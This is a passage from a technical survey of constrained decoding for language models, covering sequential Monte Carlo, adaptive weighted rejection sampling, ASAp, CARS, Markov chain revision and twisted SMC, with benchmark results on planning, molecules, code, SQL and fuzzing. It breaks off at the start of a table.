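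The planning task comes from a benchmark called Planetarium. The model reads a description of how some blocks should be arranged and writes this goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Loula and colleagues made the task easier by using only small problems and giving the model the starting arrangement, which the original task requires it to write as well. In the Planetarium paper's tests of the original task, fewer than 2% of the outputs from one small model, Gemma 1.1 7B, could be parsed as PDDL.

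For the molecule task, the model sees 20 molecules written as strings in SMILES notation and writes another. A standard measure of drug-likeness scores each molecule by combining eight properties, such as weight and solubility. The reported result is the average score across molecules, not the percentage that are correct.

The coding problems come from DS-1000, a benchmark that uses Python libraries such as Pandas and PyTorch. A program is correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. Loula and colleagues used no grammar for these problems because the model already wrote grammatical Python every time. The database questions come from the Spider benchmark, where a query is correct if it returns the same results as a reference query.

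### Which parts earned the gain

All the methods with weights or a final check used ten particles:

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data-science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking and bias correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, bias correction and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
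| Masking and expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, bias correction and expensive check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full SMC (all of these) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The data-science column has gaps because that task uses no mask, so there is no masking bias to correct. A particle's weight changes only when its program crashes.

Full SMC scored highest on every task, though on database queries its lead over the same method without resampling was only 0.002. The computationally intensive checks accounted for much of the improvement. Applying such a check to ten finished drafts raised the planning score from 0.086 with masking alone to 0.289, and the molecule score from 0.189 to 0.392. The database query score rose only from 0.559 to 0.581.

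Using the checks during generation helped further on three tasks. When Loula and colleagues added resampling to a method that already had every other component, the score rose by 0.162 on planning, 0.173 on molecules and 0.061 on data-science code. On molecules, for example, an impossible bond can appear early in the string. Resampling replaces the particle containing it at once, while the method without resampling uses computation to finish a useless molecule.

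Correcting the bias of masking had a modest effect. Without the computationally intensive check, the correction raised scores by about 0.04 on molecules and database queries but did not raise them on planning. With the check, it clearly helped only on database queries. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort these formal languages less than ordinary prose. This seems plausible because text in a formal language rarely leads to dead ends like "mortg".

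On planning, resampling with the grammar alone scored 0.401, almost as much as full SMC. This is hard to explain, since neither the grammar nor the bias correction had helped much without resampling. The compute-heavy check thus seems to add little once the algorithm resamples. But with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the grammar-only version scored 0.052 and full SMC 0.125. The check may matter more for weak models, or the larger model's result may depend on some detail of the task.

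The researchers also varied the number of particles, this time using the 8B model for data-science code as well. On data-science code and database queries, full SMC with five particles did about as well as weighting without resampling with 50. On molecules, it scored much higher, 0.552 against 0.389. On planning, full SMC scored lower with five particles, 0.319 against 0.393, and needed ten to overtake weighting without resampling. Adding particles helped full SMC most on planning, where its score reached 0.611 with 50. Its score on database queries stayed at about 0.62 regardless of the number of particles.

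Loula and colleagues tried SMC steering, the older method that resamples without replacement, only on database queries, where it did no better than ordinary resampling. It scored 0.607 with five particles and three continuations of each, compared with 0.620 for ordinary resampling with ten particles, a difference within the margin of error.

### Small models against larger ones

Loula and colleagues report that on three of the four tasks, full SMC let a small model beat one more than eight times larger. Their small model was Llama 3.1 8B for data-science code and Llama 3.2 1B for the rest. The larger models were those in the main test:

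| Task | Small model, full SMC | Larger model, ordinary decoding | Larger model, full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.517 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.285 | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.348 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

Ordinary decoding means masking, except on data-science code, where it means the model alone. The small model also had the expensive checker, which the larger one lacked. When the larger model writes ten drafts and the same checker filters them, it scores 0.289 on planning and 0.346 on data-science code, well above the small model. The small model still wins only on molecules, with 0.517 against 0.392. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a checker than for SMC.

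The small model also does not save much computation. Generating ten particles with a one-billion-parameter model takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating one text with an eight-billion-parameter model. The small model mainly saves memory, which could matter to someone with a small GPU.

Loula and colleagues describe the overhead of their method as minimal, because the expensive checks took only 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules, 7 for data-science code, 11 for planning and 31 for database queries. These figures leave out the work of generating ten texts instead of one. A GPU can extend ten particles together, so generation takes much less than ten times as long, but on a busy server the extra particles use capacity that could have gone to other requests. Even 31 milliseconds is not always negligible, since Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 6 milliseconds to generate a token in the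 XGrammar test described earlier, although on different hardware.

The checkers mostly use CPU time, which is cheaper than GPU time. Many need to run only at certain points, such as the end of a line of Python or a clause of SQL, so the program can reuse the last result between those points.

### Whether closer sampling explains the scores

Loula and colleagues argue that the better methods score higher because their output distributions are closer to the target. To test this, they estimated each method's KL divergence from the target, up to a constant, using the average of $\log \hat{Z}$ as in the LLaMPPL paper. They ran each method 100 times on one problem from each task. When every particle in a run failed, which would make the divergence infinite, they repeated the run until it produced a valid output and adjusted the estimate for the failures.

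Methods that corrected the bias of masking came significantly closer to the target than sampling without the correction. Resampling brought a further significant improvement on planning and data-science code, but not on molecules or database queries. This matches the scores for database queries, which resampling hardly changed, but not the score for molecules, which it raised more than any other. The comparison used only one problem per task, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

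Resampling clearly improved the answers, but better sampling from the target may not be the whole reason. Weighting has the same target with and without resampling, so the two versions must reach the same score if they have enough particles. With 50 particles, the scores on molecules were still 0.569 with resampling and 0.389 without it, and on planning with the grammar alone they were 0.595 and 0.069. At least one version in each pair must be far from the target, but it isn't clear from the scores which.

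The weights are also a useful measure of confidence. Loula and colleagues grouped outputs that meant the same thing, added their weights, and compared each group's total with its score. For full SMC, the correlation was about 0.8 on planning, molecules and database queries, so a user could reasonably distrust an answer with little weight. It was only 0.37 on data-science code, where every program that hasn't crashed has the same weight and an answer's total therefore depends only on how many particles reached it.

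### Passing the checker and being right

Full SMC almost doubled the data-science score, but about 59% of the answers were still wrong. The checker runs the code on the example in the prompt and tests only for errors, not for a correct result. One problem is to compute the inverse of each column in a table, and a program that computes $-x$ instead of $1/x$ would run without errors and pass. The compute-intensive check for database queries has a similar limit, since a query can use real columns from the right tables and still answer a different question. About 38% of those answers were wrong.

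A checker that compared the code's output with the expected result would catch more mistakes, but users often can't supply that result. Even the weaker check needs an example that runs, which many requests for code don't include. It also needs a safe place to execute unfinished programs, since a line that deletes a file takes effect as soon as the checker runs it.

The planning checker uses a plan that a planning program derived from the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't have because the model is supposed to produce it. Even this checker accepts some wrong answers. If the correct goal is to have block 1 on the table and block 2 on top of it, an answer that mentions only block 1 passes, because the plan puts block 1 on the table. The good result with the grammar alone suggests that the 8B model didn't need the plan to improve, but the 0.419 for full SMC is not a fair estimate of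 performance in use.

The other two checkers are realistic because they need only a list of tables and columns for database queries and rules of chemistry for molecules. The gain on molecules is therefore the strongest evidence that the method works in practice, although the checker tests whether a molecule is possible, not whether it would make a good drug.

### Other tasks and newer models

Later work has applied the approach to other tasks, with mixed results. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* combined SMC with a tagger that checks whether each word fits a required sentence structure. This raised Llama 3 8B's score for matching the structure from 35 to about 93 out of 100, without making its text less fluent. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) used GenLM Control to produce text for language learners.

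Tuccio and colleagues compared their training method with full SMC, using ten particles, Llama 3.2 1B and their own checkers. On finding names in news text, SMC scored 0.578, compared with 0.434 for always taking the most probable permitted token. Beam search scored 0.586 while generating less than a third as much text as SMC. On translation into sign-language notation, SMC scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for taking the most probable permitted token. The compute-heavy potentials in these tests measured how faithful an unfinished output was to its source, for example by how many of the important words it covered. Such a score can easily misdirect the algorithm, because a good translation may cover some of those words late. This may explain SMC's low translation score, but Tuccio and colleagues did not establish the cause.

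All the models that Loula and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may leave less to correct. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six commercial models from 2025 on 90 goals written in plain language, many of them for testing video games. With only a carefully written prompt, the models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. These scores are not comparable with those on Planetarium, which is a different test. But only one of the 540 responses contained invalid syntax, so enforcing a grammar would have corrected almost nothing.

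Half of the goals in that test could not be expressed with the available terms, and the right answer was to say so. The most common mistake was to write a formal goal anyway, which happened 18 times across the six models. A mask that permitted only valid PDDL would have made this mistake more common, unless it also allowed refusals.

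## Rejection sampling and Markov chains as ways to sample correctly

Users of GenLM Control have to separate fast checks from slow ones because a mask tests every token in the vocabulary before each draw. Rejection sampling tests only what the model proposes. It can replace the mask inside SMC when applied to single tokens, or sample exactly from the target distribution without particles when applied to whole texts. Markov chains instead repeatedly revise a text that is already valid.

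### Rejecting one token at a time

The simplest version applies rejection sampling to the next token, redrawing until the checker accepts one. The accepted tokens follow the same distribution as with masking. The average number of draws is $1/M$, where $M$ is the share of the model's probability on permitted tokens. If $M$ is 0.9, the program needs about 1.1 checks on average, compared with 128,000 for masking, but if $M$ is one in a million, it needs a million.

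Adaptive rejection sampling removes each rejected token from the distribution, so the program never tests a forbidden token twice. Lipkin and colleagues show that a forbidden token of probability $p$ has a $p/(p+M)$ chance of being tested before the program finds a permitted one, where $M$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. The program is therefore likely to test a forbidden token only if that token is at least about as probable as all the permitted tokens together. Suppose $M$ is 0.01, one forbidden token has probability 0.9, and 90,000 others share the remaining 0.09 equally. Simple rejection needs 100 draws on average, and the adaptive version needs about 11.

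SMC also needs the value of $M$ to weight each particle. A mask gives $M$ directly, but testing only a few tokens does not. Many rejections suggest a small $M$, but one divided by the number of draws is a biased estimate of it. With simple rejection and $M = 0.5$, this estimate averages 0.69.

Lipkin and colleagues solve this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which runs a second loop:

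1. Draw tokens, removing each one that the checker rejects, until the checker permits one. The program adds this token to the text.
2. Add up the model's original probabilities for the tokens rejected so far. Call the total $r$.
3. Keep drawing, with the rejected tokens still removed, until the checker permits a token again. This may be the same token as before, and the program uses it only to end the count.
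4. Estimate the permitted share as

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1 - r}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of rejections in both loops together.

For example, suppose that one forbidden token has probability 0.5 and two permitted tokens have 0.3 and 0.2, so $M$ is 0.5. There are three possible outcomes:

| Where the program meets the forbidden token | Probability | $r$ | $n$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
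| In the first loop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| In the second loop | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| In neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average estimate is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is correct.

The same holds for any distribution. Suppose the two loops reject the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ in that order, and the first permitted token comes after $k$ of them. Let $R_i$ be the total probability of the first $i$ rejected tokens. This outcome has probability

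$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(r_i)}{1 - R_{i-1}}\right) \cdot \frac{M}{1 - R_k} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - R_n}$$

The estimate in this case is $(1 - R_k)/(n+1)$, so multiplying by it cancels the only factor that depends on $k$. Summing over the $n + 1$ possible values of $k$ then cancels the $n + 1$, leaving $M$ times the probability that a single loop rejects exactly these tokens. Those probabilities sum to one over all possible sequences, so the average estimate is $M$.

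A single estimate can be far off, as the table shows, but SMC still approaches the target distribution if its weights are right on average. The drawback of the noise is that it makes the weights more uneven. Extra loops would reduce the noise, but Lipkin and colleagues found that one was enough in practice.

If nearly all the probability is on forbidden tokens, the program could spend a long time on a particle that resampling will probably drop. Lipkin and colleagues describe a variant that stops the first loop once the rejected probability passes a threshold. It then draws one last token and gives the particle a weight of zero if that token is forbidden.

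### Results on five tasks

Lipkin and colleagues tested AWRS on the database, planning and molecule tasks from the GenLM Control study and on two new tasks. In one, the model had to write JSON that matched a given schema. In the other, it had to write a string matching one of 402 patterns too complex for a finite automaton to recognize, such as text inside any number of nested brackets. All the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and the database, JSON and pattern tasks used its instruction-tuned version.

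| Task | Model alone | Token rejection without weights | Ten drafts, checked at the end | SMC drawing from the unmasked model, ten particles | SMC with AWRS, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
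| Patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.990 |

The researchers found full masking practical only for pattern matching. Full masking took 6.91 seconds per string there, while token rejection was just as accurate and about 50 times faster, at 0.13 seconds. AWRS typically checked only two or three tokens per step. But the mask in this comparison called a general-purpose checker on every token. Tools such as XGrammar compute masks for ordinary grammars in a fraction of a millisecond, so AWRS is mainly useful for rules that those tools can't handle.

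Enforcing the pattern helped more than using a bigger model. Llama 3.2 1B matched the pattern 15.9% of the time without enforcement and 97.4% of the time with AWRS and five particles. Llama 3.3 70B matched it 81.8% of the time without enforcement.

The weights and extra particles helped most on planning, where they raised the score from 0.180 to 0.528. They made no difference on molecules and patterns. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the checkers for those two tasks are exact: they allow a prefix only if some valid text begins with it. With such checkers, generating one text by token rejection may be enough, and it takes less than half as long as using five particles.

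AWRS isn't always the best use of time either. On database queries, five AWRS particles took 5.33 seconds and ten checked drafts took 2.76 seconds, and their scores differed by less than the margin of error. On JSON, AWRS scored higher than SMC without a mask but took 10.5 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds. AWRS was faster and more accurate on planning and molecules.

### Why enforcement fell short of 100%

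The JSON score is the share of outputs that match the schema, so about a tenth of the outputs broke the rule that AWRS was supposed to enforce. AWRS can only enforce what the checker detects in an unfinished text. The JSON checker parses the document as the model writes it, and it detects some violations immediately but others only when the document is complete. If a checker detects a missing field only after the final bracket, it will forbid the end marker, but the model can no longer add the field.

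Length limits also cause failures. Lipkin and colleagues cut off JSON documents after 350 tokens and pattern strings after 32, even if incomplete. They did not publish a breakdown of the failures, but the limit probably explains most of the 1% of pattern strings that failed, since the pattern checker is exact.

### Learning from earlier texts

SHIM, the correction method described earlier, trains a predictor to approximate $c(u)$, the probability that the model ends with a valid text when it continues freely from prefix $u$. In 2024, Kanghee Park, Jiayu Wang and colleagues named the problem grammar-aligned decoding and proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that instead learns $c$ from the texts the program has already generated.

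ASAp starts by assuming that $c$ is 1 for every permitted prefix, so it samples its first text just as plain masking would. As it generates the text, it records which tokens the grammar forbids at each step. It then sets $c$ to zero for those tokens, works backwards through the text to lower $c$ for each earlier prefix to match, and uses the new values to sample the next text. Because ASAp treats every unexplored continuation as valid, its estimates of $c$ start too high and can only fall.

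In the earlier five-bit example, masking returns 00000 half the time instead of 1 time in 17. If ASAp's first string is 00000, the program encounters every forbidden branch and its estimate of $c$ after a first 0 becomes exactly 1/16, so all later strings follow the target exactly. But if the first string starts with 1, the program gets no information about the branch starting with 0. The second string is 00000 in 28% of runs and the fourth in 11%, compared with the correct 5.9%.

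ASAp reaches the target distribution in the limit, but can move away from it first. Suppose two equally likely openings each lead to a valid text 1% of the time. Once ASAp has explored the first opening thoroughly, its estimate is 1% for the first but still 100% for the second. It then chooses the second opening 99% of the time, although the correct share is 50%.

In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write test files for the database engine SQLite. After 100 files, ASAp's output was further from the target than plain masking's. They report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many errors, because it has to discover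 each one.

ASAp's bookkeeping can also be slow. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took 18.9 seconds per valid query on their easiest database, compared with 1.7 to 4.0 seconds for masking and SHIM. With a full SQL grammar, one ASAp query took about 84 minutes. Particle methods are usually a better choice because they correct the bias within a single run and need no record of earlier samples.

### Discarding drafts but remembering why they failed

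ASAp's early texts are biased because masking forces each of them to be valid. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), by Parys and colleagues, keeps a similar record of errors but lets the model make new ones. It discards any invalid draft, which keeps the sampling exact.

CARS stores dead prefixes, which no valid text begins with, in a tree whose branches are tokens. For each prefix $u$ in the tree, it also stores $a(u)$, the probability that the model, continuing from $u$, avoids every dead prefix found so far. This value is 1 wherever the program has found nothing wrong. The algorithm repeats three steps:

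1. Write a draft, drawing each token $v$ after prefix $u$ with probability $p(v \mid u)\, a(uv)/a(u)$.
2. Return the draft if it is valid, and discard it otherwise.
3. At every position the draft passed through, add all the tokens that the grammar forbids there to the tree, and update the stored probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities in the first step over a whole text cancels all the intermediate values of $a$, so a valid text $x$ has probability $p(x)/a(\text{start})$. Because $a(\text{start})$ is the same for all of them, the relative probabilities of valid texts stay correct however little the program has learned, and its errors only affect how many drafts it discards.

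In the five-bit example, 17 of the 32 strings are valid, so the first draft has a 53% chance of passing. If that draft starts with 01, the program marks the prefix as dead, which removes eight invalid strings. Each of the remaining 24 strings then has probability 1/24, and the next draft has a 71% chance of passing. Once a draft has gone through 0000, the program has identified every dead prefix and discards no more drafts.

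The third step distinguishes CARS from older adaptive rejection methods, which rule out only the error that ended the draft. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1. The model writes "0++", which fails at the second plus sign. Ruling out "0++" alone removes 0.09 of the total probability. CARS also rules out every invalid first token and every invalid token after "0", removing about 0.64 in total. It uses valid drafts in the same way, since these also pass points where the model could have chosen an invalid token.

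Parys and colleagues prove that, as the tree grows, the chance of accepting a draft never falls and the expected probability removed per draft never increases. A user can therefore stop updating the tree once progress slows, and the samples will still be exact. They also stay exact if the program skips the update at a position where checking every token is too slow.

The table shows how many drafts Llama 3.1 8B needed to produce 100 valid outputs. The first three rows cover files for testing software, and the other three cover classes of industrial chemicals.

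| Output | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| JSON files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 130 |
| SQLite test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,004 |
| Acrylates | about 2,100 (extrapolated) | 871 | 277 |
| Isocyanates | 139 | 132 | 132 |
| Chain extenders | 105 | 106 | 108 |

CARS avoids many rejected drafts when the model often violates the constraint and the grammar allows few tokens at each step, but it helps little when most drafts already pass.

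The software tests used fuzzing, where a program mutates a set of starting files into thousands of new inputs and runs the software on them. The starting files need to be valid, or the software will reject them immediately, and varied, so that they reach different parts of the code. The fuzzer executed an average of 7,984 lines of code when it started with XML files from CARS, and 7,117 with files from masking. This is good evidence that the bias of masking can worsen practical results, as well as moving samples away from the target distribution.

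The comparison with particles is less clear. Parys and colleagues tested database queries with ten AWRS particles and with ten steps of the Markov chain method by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| AWRS, ten particles | 56.7% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 56.9% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
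| Plain rejection | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| CARS | 57.8% | 59.3% | 61.4% |

Plain rejection and CARS sample from the same distribution, so the 1.3-point gap between them on the 14B model must be due to chance. The gaps between CARS and AWRS are about as large, at 1.1 to 1.8 points, although CARS does better on all three models. The saving in computation is much clearer, since CARS needed only 1.06 to 1.11 drafts per query, while the other two methods generated ten texts for each.

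The benefit of exact sampling depends heavily on the task. On acrylates with Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry software could parse 93% of the molecules from CARS, compared with 57% to 61% for masking, AWRS and the Markov chain. On chain extenders, all the methods scored between 91% and 95%.

Parys and colleagues could not complete a single fuzzing file with AWRS on their hardware. They used only ten particles, so the failure may reflect the software they used more than the method. Several of them also worked on ASAp and the Markov chain method, but not on AWRS, so an independent comparison would be useful.

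The tree can take up a lot of memory because each position stores numbers for the whole vocabulary. With Llama 3.1, each position takes about 751 kilobytes. The median run used 431 megabytes, but one planning task used 285 gigabytes. Parys and colleagues estimate that freezing the tree after 100 samples would have limited that task to about 2.5 gigabytes while preserving at least 70% of the eventual improvement in acceptance. Updating the tree took only about 4% of the running time.

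CARS works badly when errors appear late and in many different places. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failed draft rules out only one of an enormous number of ways to reach that position. In one test, every SQLite file had to contain a timeout setting that the model almost never wrote. Fewer than 0.1% of 2,000 drafts passed with CARS, and none passed with plain rejection sampling.

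When the prompt included the SQLite grammar, CARS did not reach 100 valid files from Llama 3.1 8B within 2,000 drafts. A simpler version that learns only which first tokens are invalid reached 100 in about 1,560. CARS rules out everything that the simpler version does, so it should never need more drafts on average. The gap looks too large for chance alone and may come from the implementation.

CARS is better than particles when someone wants many varied outputs from one prompt and the model satisfies the rule reasonably often. The samples are then exact and independent, and the user doesn't have to choose a number of particles. Particles are better when valid drafts are extremely rare but a partial check can steer the model towards them, or when a service must keep to a fixed amount of computation.

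### Revising a valid text

The Markov chain method never discards a whole draft without having another valid text to return. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total is too hard to compute. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Generate a valid text with masking.
2. Choose a position in the current text, keep everything before it, and write a new ending with masking.
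3. Replace the current text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times and return the current text.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The acceptance rate $Z$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the program doesn't need to compute it.

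The researchers tested three ways to choose the position. "Uniform" picks any position with equal probability, "Priority" favours positions where the model was uncertain about the next token, and "Restart" always goes back to the beginning and writes a new text. Masking produces a text with probability $p(x)/W(x)$, where $W(x) = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$ is the same importance weight that SMC uses. For Restart, the acceptance probability therefore simplifies to $\min(1, W(x')/W(x))$, so a new text $x'$ always replaces the current text $x$ if its weight is higher.

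In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 1 has weight 1 and 00000 has weight 1/16. A chain at 00000 moves whenever the program proposes a different string, while a chain at any other string accepts a proposal of 00000 with probability 1/16. The table compares the chain with weighted particles that never resample.

| Strings generated | 00000 returned by Restart | 00000 returned by particles |
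|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| Target | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Restart does slightly better here because its error shrinks by a constant factor, 15/32, at every step.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance from the target never increases between steps and eventually falls to zero. The proof requires each step to have some chance of restarting from the beginning. It covers all three versions but does not establish how many steps are enough.

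For Restart, the error after $k$ steps is at most $(1-Z)^k$. Since no weight exceeds 1, the chain moves to a given text $y$ with probability at least $p(y)/W(y) \times W(y) = p(y)$, which equals $Z\,g(y)$ for a valid text. Each step therefore has at least a $Z$ chance of acting like a fresh draw from the target. In the five-bit example, $1 - Z$ is 15/32. But if only 1 draft in 250 is valid, the bound is still 0.96 after ten steps. In the worst case, Restart can therefore need about as many drafts as rejection sampling, although it always has a valid text to return.

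Measured results were much better than this bound. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran ten steps on 36 tasks that involved writing short formulas and parsing English sentences. On average, Restart reduced the estimated KL divergence by a factor of 5.1 compared with masking, Priority by 2.4 and Uniform by 2.1. Restart's result is surprising because it is the only version that never builds on the current text.

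They also used the method for fuzzing. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained drafts were valid SQLite test files, so plain rejection was impractical. For each method, they generated 100 starting files and ran the fuzzer five times for an hour each. The fuzzer reached 25.0% of the branches in SQLite's code with files from a tool that writes randomly from the grammar without a language model, 28.3% with masking, 32.4% with Restart, 32.9% with Uniform and 33.7% with Priority.

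All three versions clearly beat masking, but the farther a version was from the target, the better it did. The researchers suggest that Priority may be better at exploring variants of the same file, which helps find new branches. The differences between the three are small, and the experiment used one model and one prompt for each type of file. Still, the sampler closest to the target may not always produce the most useful set of texts.

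In later tests by Parys and colleagues, ten steps of the Markov chain worked about as well for fuzzing as exact sampling with CARS. On XML files from Llama 3.1 8B, the fuzzer covered 7,964 lines with the chain and 7,984 with CARS. On JSON files from Qwen2.5 7B, it covered 3,190 lines with the chain and 3,090 with CARS. However, the chain generated ten texts for every one it returned, while CARS generated between one and five.

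The chain is easy to add to existing masking software and keeps only one or two texts in memory. A user can stop it after any step and still have a valid text. It is therefore preferable to particles when memory is short, or when valid drafts are too rare for CARS. The main drawback is delay, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes, while a GPU can extend ten particles at once. The chain also has to finish each new ending before comparing it with the old one, whereas SMC can drop a text like the "mortg" example as soon as it gets stuck.

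## Estimating whether an unfinished text can still satisfy the constraint

SMC can drop a text like the "mortg" example only after the model has written it. A program that could estimate each prefix's chance of ending in a valid text would steer away from "mortgage" at the start. The two main ways to get this estimate are to train a neural network to predict it and to replace the language model, for this calculation, with a much simpler model whose probability can be computed exactly.

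### The ideal twist function

A twist function is a potential that estimates how likely a prefix is to end in a valid text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the ideal twist function for a hard constraint is this probability itself, up to a constant factor:

$$\psi^*(x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\, b(x)$$

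Here $x_{>t}$ is the text the model might write after the prefix $x_{\le t}$. For the empty prefix, $\psi^*$ equals the acceptance rate $Z$, and for a finished text it equals $b(x)$. ASAp and SHIM both estimate $\psi^*$.

A program that could compute $\psi^*$ could draw each token $v$ after a prefix $u$ with probability $p(v \mid u)\,\psi^*(uv)/\psi^*(u)$. As in CARS, the intermediate values of $\psi^*$ cancel when these probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, leaving the target distribution $p(x)\,b(x)/Z$. The program would need only one particle and would never discard a draft.

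*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random bits and exactly one must be 1, so 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. Masking allows either first bit, but a text that starts with 1 can only become 100, so 100 appears half the time. The ideal twist function corrects this by weighting each first bit by the fraction of its possible endings that are valid, which is half after a 0 and a quarter after a 1. The program should therefore choose 0 twice as often as 1, which makes the three valid strings equally likely.

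A prefix checker is a crude approximation of the ideal twist function $\psi^*$, since at best it returns 1 wherever $\psi^*$ is above zero. It gives no guidance on a rule that requires the word "amazing", whereas $\psi^*$ would be higher after "The view was absolutely" than after "The invoice number is".

Nobody can compute $\psi^*$ for a real model and an arbitrary rule, but SMC can work with an estimate $\psi_t$. If the program draws tokens from a proposal $q$, each particle's weight changes at each step by the factor

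$$\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(x_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{<t})}$$

At the last step, the real checker replaces $\psi_t$. The earlier estimates then cancel over the whole text, as the prefix scores do in GenLM Control. A poor twist function therefore wastes particles but does not change the target, unless it assigns zero to a prefix that could still satisfy the constraint.

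A twist function can guide SMC through the weights alone, so that resampling favours promising particles, or it can also shape the proposal, which becomes proportional to $p(v \mid u)\,\psi(uv)$. Shaping the proposal requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues use a network that outputs all these values at once, as a language model does with next-token probabilities.

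### Training a network to predict success

Zhao and colleagues train the network with a method they call contrastive twist learning. Let $\pi_t$ be the distribution over prefixes that is proportional to $p(x_{\le t})\,\psi_t(x_{\le t})$. Training minimizes the sum, over all positions, of the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to this one:

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(g(x_{\le t}) \,\|\, \pi_t(x_{\le t})\big)$$

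Each update uses a positive set of prefixes drawn from the target distribution and a negative set drawn from $\pi_t$ as the network currently defines it. The update raises the network's output on the positive set and lowers it on the negative set. These adjustments cancel on average once the two sets have the same distribution. This KL divergence is large when $\pi_t$ gives little probability to a prefix that is likely under the target, so training discourages the network from ruling out good prefixes.

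The positive set is hard to build because it requires valid texts, which the network is supposed to help find. Zhao and colleagues mostly approximate it by generating a batch of texts with the current twist function and weighting each text using the real checker. If no text in the batch is valid, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing from that batch.

The first experiment used a hard constraint. TinyStories, a very small model that writes children's stories, had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with ten tokens that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such tests are meant to find a model's rare harmful outputs before its users do. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of drafts to produce one such text, and weighting drafts from the unmodified model generally found none. Resampling with the learned twist function found some when there were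 enough particles. Drawing tokens from the twisted proposal worked with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

### Bounds on both sides

Zhao and colleagues needed to know how close each of these samplers was to the target distribution. The LLaMPPL paper uses the average of $\log \hat{Z}$ as a lower bound on $\log Z$, but a low value could mean either that the sampler is poor or that valid texts are rare.

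Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from the target. The program places this sample among the particles and keeps at least one copy of it through every resampling step. Over such runs, the average of $\log \hat{Z}$ is never below $\log Z$. The gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the KL divergence from sampler to target plus the divergence from target to sampler, so if the gap is small, both divergences are small.

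In the three-bit example with one particle and masking, the text 100 has a weight of 1/4, and the other two valid texts each have a weight of 1/2. Masking produces 100 half the time, so $\log \hat{Z}$ averages −1.04. With exact samples, 100 appears a third of the time, and the average is −0.92. The true value, $\log(3/8)$, is −0.98. The two averages differ by 0.12 nats, which in this case equals the sum of the two divergences.

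The test would be most useful when almost no draft satisfies the constraint, but exact samples are hard to get in those cases. Infilling is an exception, because the program can let the model write a complete text and then treat its ending as the fixed passage. The beginning is then an exact sample of what should precede that passage.

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare six ways of training a proposal on three tasks. The first two tasks had soft targets, which weighted each text by a classifier's probability that it was toxic or a one-star review, respectively. In the third, the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token passage. The table shows the divergence in nats from the target to each proposal, with a single draw and no resampling.

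| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
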